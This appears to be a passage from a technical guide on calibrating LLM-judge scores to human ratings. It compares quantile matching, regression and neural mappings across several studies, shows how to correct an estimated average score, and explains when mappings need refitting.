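With few labels, changing one human score can also shift the map by a full point. If one of the human 3s had been a 4, only 80% of the human scores would be 3 or lower, and a judge score of 8 would become 4 instead of 3. A smoother version sorts both sets of scores and maps each judge score to the average of the human scores in the same positions. The four 8s take positions six to nine, where the human scores are 2, 3, 3 and 3, so an 8 becomes 2.75.

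The mappings also differ on judge scores missing from the calibration set. For a judge score of 10, the affine fit gives 3.83, quantile matching gives 4, and isotonic regression gives 2.8 if it extends its last value. None of these values is based on texts that the judge scored 10.

### Regression on several judge outputs

A mapping from one score has to treat all texts with that score alike. Regression on several outputs can separate them:

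predicted human score = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

The inputs might be scores from several judges, or one judge's scores on several criteria. Two texts with the same overall score can then get different predictions, so this kind of mapping can improve the ranking as well as the scale. It can also make the ranking worse if the weights fit noise in the calibration set. Ridge regression reduces that risk by minimizing the squared error plus a penalty for large weights.

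The constant a matters when predictions need to match the human scale. *Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a regression on ten judges' scores among its baselines, but without a constant. Suppose a judge scores on a 0–1 scale and is always 0.2 too high, giving 0.4 and 0.8 to texts that deserve 0.2 and 0.6. Without a constant, the best weight is 0.7, and the predictions are 0.28 and 0.56. With a constant, the regression would predict 0.2 and 0.6 exactly. The omission does little harm in that paper because it measures Kendall's correlation, which depends only on the order of the scores.

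*LLM-Rubric* (2025) uses a small neural network in place of a weighted sum. The network takes a language model's answer probabilities for several rubric questions and predicts the ratings individual human judges would give.

The mapping can also use the judge's written explanation as an input. *Quantitative LLM Judges* (2025) fits generalized linear models, which include ordinary and logistic regression, to numerical representations that an unchanged language model produces from text. The journal version by Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2026), *Quantitative LLM Judges Using Post-Hoc Score Calibration*, describes the inputs as the judge's explanation and score. The original score is a separate term, so the regression can use it alone if the explanation adds nothing. In principle, this makes the corrected judge at least as good as the original. With few labels, though, the regression can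 learn false patterns from the explanations and do worse on new texts.

*RULERS* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which also circulates as *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, combines regression with quantile matching. A language model first turns the rubric into a fixed checklist of 20 items. The judge marks each item 0, 1 or 2 and quotes evidence from the text, and software turns the results into scores for a few traits, such as organisation. For one student essay, ridge regression combined eight inputs into one number: four trait scores, the logarithm of the essay's length, the judge's confidence, its uncertainty and an indicator for ties. Quantile matching then mapped that number onto the human 1–6 scale.

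To measure how much the checklist adds, the researchers applied the same two-step calibration to simpler methods. The table compares the full system with GPT-4o-mini's direct score, using quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) on separate test texts.

| Dataset | Direct score, 50 labels | Direct score, 200 labels | RULERS, 50 labels | RULERS, 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 (essays) | 0.541 | 0.541 | 0.693 | 0.708 |
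| DREsS (essays by English learners) | 0.286 | 0.345 | 0.462 | 0.529 |
| SummHF (summaries) | 0.362 | 0.366 | 0.281 | 0.398 |
| WebNLG (descriptions of data) | 0.540 | 0.561 | 0.582 | 0.614 |

On ASAP 2.0, calibration raised the direct score's QWK by 0.083, and the checklist added another 0.166. On SummHF, the direct score did better than the checklist with 50 labels but worse with 200. That pattern makes sense because the regression also uses squares and products of its inputs. Eight inputs can produce 44 terms, which is a lot to estimate from 50 labels.

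These results don't show how far the scores were from human ones in points. QWK tends to be higher when scores have the full human spread, which quantile matching supplies. If the raters gave longer essays higher scores, a regression that includes essay length will too, and students could raise their scores by padding.

### A comparison on five datasets

Subasic and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of mappings, using SummEval, HelpSteer2, FLASK, BiGGen Bench and UPHELD, a set of multi-turn conversations. All five use five-point scales. Four judges (GPT-5, Kimi K3, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-30B) produced about 62,600 scores. The researchers fitted a separate mapping for each combination of dataset, attribute and judge, then tested it on the held-out 30% of the data. They repeated each set-up three times.

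Their own proposal, streaming quantile matching, updates the map after every new human label but is otherwise the same as the method described above. On a five-point scale, it only has to store how many times each judge score and each human score has occurred.

The table shows median results over all combinations. The figures for raw scores follow from the percentage improvements in the paper.

| Method | Mean absolute error | Wasserstein distance | Exact match |
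|---|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | 0.77 | 0.36 | 42% |
| Streaming quantile matching | 0.53 | 0.26 | 55% |
| Few-shot exemplars | 0.52 | 0.31 | 56% |
| Linear regression | 0.55 | 0.36 | 56% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.57 | 0.40 | 57% |
| Median scaling | 0.71 | 0.43 | 45% |

Quantile matching reduced the error by about 31%. A method called "few-shot exemplars" did slightly better on error but worse on Wasserstein distance. It finds the calibration texts whose judge scores are closest to the new text's and takes a weighted average of their human scores. Despite its name, it puts no examples in the prompt.

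Isotonic regression reduced error, as you would expect from calibration, but it moved the judge's score distribution slightly further from the human one. Minimising squared error pulls scores towards the middle, which on a five-point scale can remove the 1s and 5s altogether.

Calibration did not change the median rank correlation with human scores (Spearman's ρ = 0.494, Kendall's τ = 0.450), so the gain came from adjusting the scores to the human scale rather than from judging the texts better.

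A version of quantile matching that uses the judge's probabilities for all five scores reduced the Wasserstein distance to 0.24 but had the same median error. It took about 50 times as long to run but still added little to the judge's running time.

Quantile matching's lead over other methods is less certain than its lead over raw scores. Methods that refit as labels arrive produce a result at many checkpoints, while isotonic regression produces only one. A figure that breaks down these results labels them "best-checkpoint". If the researchers picked each method's best checkpoint using the held-out texts, methods with more checkpoints had more chances to get a low error by luck. Elsewhere in the paper, the gap is much smaller, with an average error of 0.61 for streaming quantile matching and 0.63 for the best method fitted once.

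The paper also reports some results inconsistently. Its main results table lists 17 methods, but the conclusion mentions 15. Dawid–Skene ranks second in the table but sixth in the conclusion. Quantile matching comes first in 7 of 15 combinations of dataset and measure according to the table, but in 11 according to the text. These discrepancies don't affect the finding that calibration helped, which held for 14 of the 17 methods in a significance test.

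More labels made little difference. For methods fitted once, going from 10% of the available labels to all of them reduced the error by only 4.3%. For methods that update continuously, stopping after 200 labels typically gave about the same error as using every label, and stopping after 100 gave an error about 2% higher. Simple mappings have few quantities to estimate, so extra labels soon stop improving them much.

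On BiGGen Bench, no method got within 5% of the reference error, an average of about 0.65 points for methods fitted once. Subasic and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark's rubrics, which differ from one item to the next. A judge might be too lenient on a safety rubric and too strict on a reasoning rubric, and a single mapping can only apply the average correction, even if it is fitted on more labels.

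Calibration also brought some cheaper judges close to expensive ones. It closed 84% of the gap in error between GPT-OSS-20b and GPT-5, leaving a difference of 0.023 points. But the gap between the much smaller Qwen3.5-2b and GPT-5 grew from 0.082 to 0.197. Qwen3.5-2b's many unparseable replies may be part of the reason.

### Straight lines and curves

A straight-line mapping stops improving once there are enough labels to estimate its slope and intercept. A more flexible mapping can keep improving with more labels if the relationship between judge and human scores is curved. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) compared the two kinds of mapping using 100 and 1,500 labelled texts, with 200 others for testing.

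The linear method was a Bayesian regression, which combines the data with a weak starting assumption that the judge's scores are roughly right. The flexible method was a neural ODE, a small neural network that moves each score towards its corrected value in many small steps.

| Method | Labels | Error in the average | Mean absolute error | Pearson's r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | – | 0.711 | 0.738 | 0.896 |
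| Linear | 100 | 0.035 | 0.356 | 0.896 |
| Linear | 1,500 | 0.041 | 0.359 | 0.896 |
| Neural ODE | 100 | 0.076 | 0.340 | 0.917 |
| Neural ODE | 1,500 | 0.039 | 0.320 | 0.922 |

With 100 labels, both methods removed most of the bias and about half of the error. The linear method did not improve with another 1,400 labels, and 50 repetitions with new random data confirmed this. The neural method improved slightly with the extra labels, but Morandi ran it only once for each number of labels.

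The experiment used GPT-4's scores in place of human ratings, and instead of using a real judge, Morandi generated the judge's scores from GPT-4's with a formula. The formula included a curve that a straight line can't undo, so the design gave the neural method room to improve on a linear one. The results show that a flexible mapping can learn such a curve, but not how often real judges have one. Isotonic regression and quantile matching are much simpler and could also fit a curve, but neither appears in the results table.

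Morandi also suggests fixing the judge's prompt instead of correcting its scores if the fitted slope is probably below 0.3, because the judge's scores then hardly follow human ratings. This threshold assumes that both sets of scores use the same range. An accurate judge on a 0–100 scale would have a slope of about 0.04 when predicting 1–5 ratings.

### Using one calibration set for new texts

A mapping would be more useful if it also worked on kinds of text it wasn't fitted on. Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, using judges that rated conversations from 0 to 10. They fitted the mappings on CANDOR, a collection of recorded conversations between strangers, and based the human score on the participants' survey answers about how well the conversation went.

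The table shows the average Wasserstein distance between corrected judge scores and human scores for conversations outside the calibration set. The researchers picked each "chosen" set as the best of 1,000 random candidates, using other judges' scores so that the set wasn't tailored to the judge being tested.

| Mapping | 8 random | 32 random | 128 random | 32 chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
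| Constant offset | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Affine, least squares | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Affine, smallest Wasserstein distance | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Mean and spread | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Lowest and highest score | 0.95 | 1.11 | 0.96 | 0.81 |

Matching the lowest and highest scores did worst, probably because it relies on the two most unusual conversations. With eight random conversations, even a constant offset made the match worse. Züfle and colleagues recommend running any new judge on a fixed set of 32 chosen conversations, then matching the mean and spread of its scores to those of the human scores. The set contains about 18 hours of conversation, so even 32 items can be a lot for people to rate.

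The least-squares fit looks poor here mainly because the table compares only the distributions of scores. The judges' rank correlations with the human scores were low, at 0.32 for the best judge, so least squares predicts close to the average for every conversation. Matching the human spread gives a distribution closer to the human one but, as shown earlier, a larger squared error.

Züfle and colleagues then applied the mappings to 200 calls about flight bookings, in which a person spoke either to another person or to one of four AI systems. The mapping that matched mean and spread reduced the average distance between judges' distributions of overall scores from 1.44 to 0.29. It therefore put the judges on a similar scale for conversations unlike those it was fitted on.

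But similar distributions don't show that the scores are accurate. This test compared judges with one another, because people had only picked the better of two calls, not scored them from 0 to 10. Squeezing every judge's scores towards the same average would also have reduced the distance. On which agent had handled the task better, no judge matched people's choices more often than a rule of always picking the shorter call, which was right 65.0% of the time. Human raters agreed with one another 84.2% of the time. Calibration couldn't improve the judges' agreement with people, because it left each judge's ranking of the calls unchanged.

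Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2024), in *Large Language Models for Psycholinguistic Plausibility Pretesting*, found that the same line may suit several datasets. They had models rate the plausibility of sentences from 1 to 7, and the lines relating model ratings to human ones were similar on three of four datasets. They therefore fitted a line on three datasets and applied it to the fourth without using any of its human ratings. However, they evaluated the results by varying the cut-off for accepting a sentence, and a linear map doesn't affect that test. The similar lines are encouraging, but the study didn't measure how far the transferred scores were from human ones.

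These results support collecting a small calibration set for each new task. They roughly agree with earlier evidence from *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, which suggested that fitted maps are unreliable below about 40 items. One to two hundred labels seem enough for a simple mapping on one attribute, but regression on many inputs needs more.

### Correcting an average

If you only need the average human score, you don't have to correct each text. Suppose a judge scores 10,000 answers and gives them an average of 3.9. People rate a random sample of these answers and give them an average of 3.4, while the judge's average for the same sample is 4.0. The judge is 0.6 points too high on the sample, so the corrected average is:

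3.9 + (3.4 − 4.0) = 3.3

The result is lower than the human raters' 3.4 because the sample happened to contain answers that the judge rated slightly better than those in the full set.

The judge's average for all 10,000 answers is known exactly. The uncertainty comes from estimating the judge's bias on a sample, so the standard error depends on how much the difference between human and judge scores varies from one answer to the next:

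standard error = (s_d / √n) × √(1 − n/N)

Here s_d is the standard deviation of those differences, n is the number of labelled answers and N is the number of all answers. If s_d is 0.8 and people rated 200 answers, the standard error is 0.056. The 95% confidence interval is 3.3 ± 1.96 × 0.056, or about 3.19 to 3.41.

The judge makes the estimate more precise only if its scores correlate strongly enough with human scores. Suppose the human scores have a standard deviation of 1.0 and the judge's 0.9. The s_d of 0.8 then implies a correlation of 0.65. Using the 200 human ratings alone would give a wider interval, 3.4 ± 0.14. If the correlation were 0.3, s_d would be 1.13, and the corrected average would be less precise than the average of the human ratings alone.

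You can avoid that problem by multiplying the adjustment for the sample by the least-squares slope b:

estimate = 3.4 + b × (3.9 − 4.0)

With a correlation of 0.65, b is 0.72 and the estimate is 3.33. In a large sample, this version is at least as precise as using human ratings alone. Adding the judge improves precision as much as collecting about 73% more human labels would at a correlation of 0.65, but only as much as 10% more would at 0.3.

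These intervals rest on several assumptions:

- The labelled answers are a random sample of the full set. If people rated mainly answers with low judge scores, the estimate needs weights to make up for it.
- The same judge, prompt and scale produced every score.
- The answers are independent. Several summaries of one article count for less than the same number of summaries of different articles.
- The sample is large enough for the normal approximation, which may fail if a few answers have huge errors.

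The interval also covers only sampling error. If the raters are too generous, the corrected average will be too high. If the 10,000 answers are a sample from a larger stream, the interval for the whole stream is slightly wider.

Comparing two systems requires a labelled sample from each, because the judge may favour one of them. With the figures above and 200 labels per system, the interval for the difference between their averages would be about ±0.16. A smaller difference could be due to chance.

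### Separate maps, fair tests and refitting

Each attribute needs its own mapping, as in the comparison by Subasic and colleagues, because a shared offset would average over differences between attributes, just as it does over differences between languages.

Splitting the labels by rubric leaves fewer for each mapping. As a compromise, Morandi describes fitting a line for each rubric but moving the lines for rubrics with few labels towards the average line. This could make a rubric with only five labels usable, but the experiment didn't test this because it covered only one rubric.

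You also have to test a mapping on texts that weren't used to fit it. If you try several mappings and keep the one that does best on the test texts, those texts no longer give a fair test of it, so you need a third group. *Who Judges the Judge?* splits its data 60-20-20 for this reason. Related texts should go in the same group. SummEval has 16 summaries of each article, and if some are in the calibration set and others in the test set, a regression on text features can learn what people thought of that article's summaries. A constant offset would benefit little from this overlap.

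A mapping is specific to one judge and one prompt, and a new version of the same model can need a very different correction. *GIM* (2026) had five judges score the same set of answers, which 53 model configurations gave to 820 prompts. It estimated each judge's leniency relative to the average of the five, in logits, a unit that stretches the ends of a 0–1 scale. Gemini 3 Flash was more lenient than average (+0.560), and Gemini 3.5 Flash was stricter (−0.296). At that gap, Gemini 3 Flash would give about 0.7 to an answer that Gemini 3.5 Flash would give 0.5.

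A company that calibrated the older model and then switched to the newer one without refitting would subtract points from a judge that was already strict. It can refit the mapping without new human ratings by running the new judge on the old calibration set, as long as the texts and the raters' standards haven't changed. It needs new ratings when the texts change, for instance when the chatbot being evaluated improves so much that the old set contains few answers as good as the current ones.
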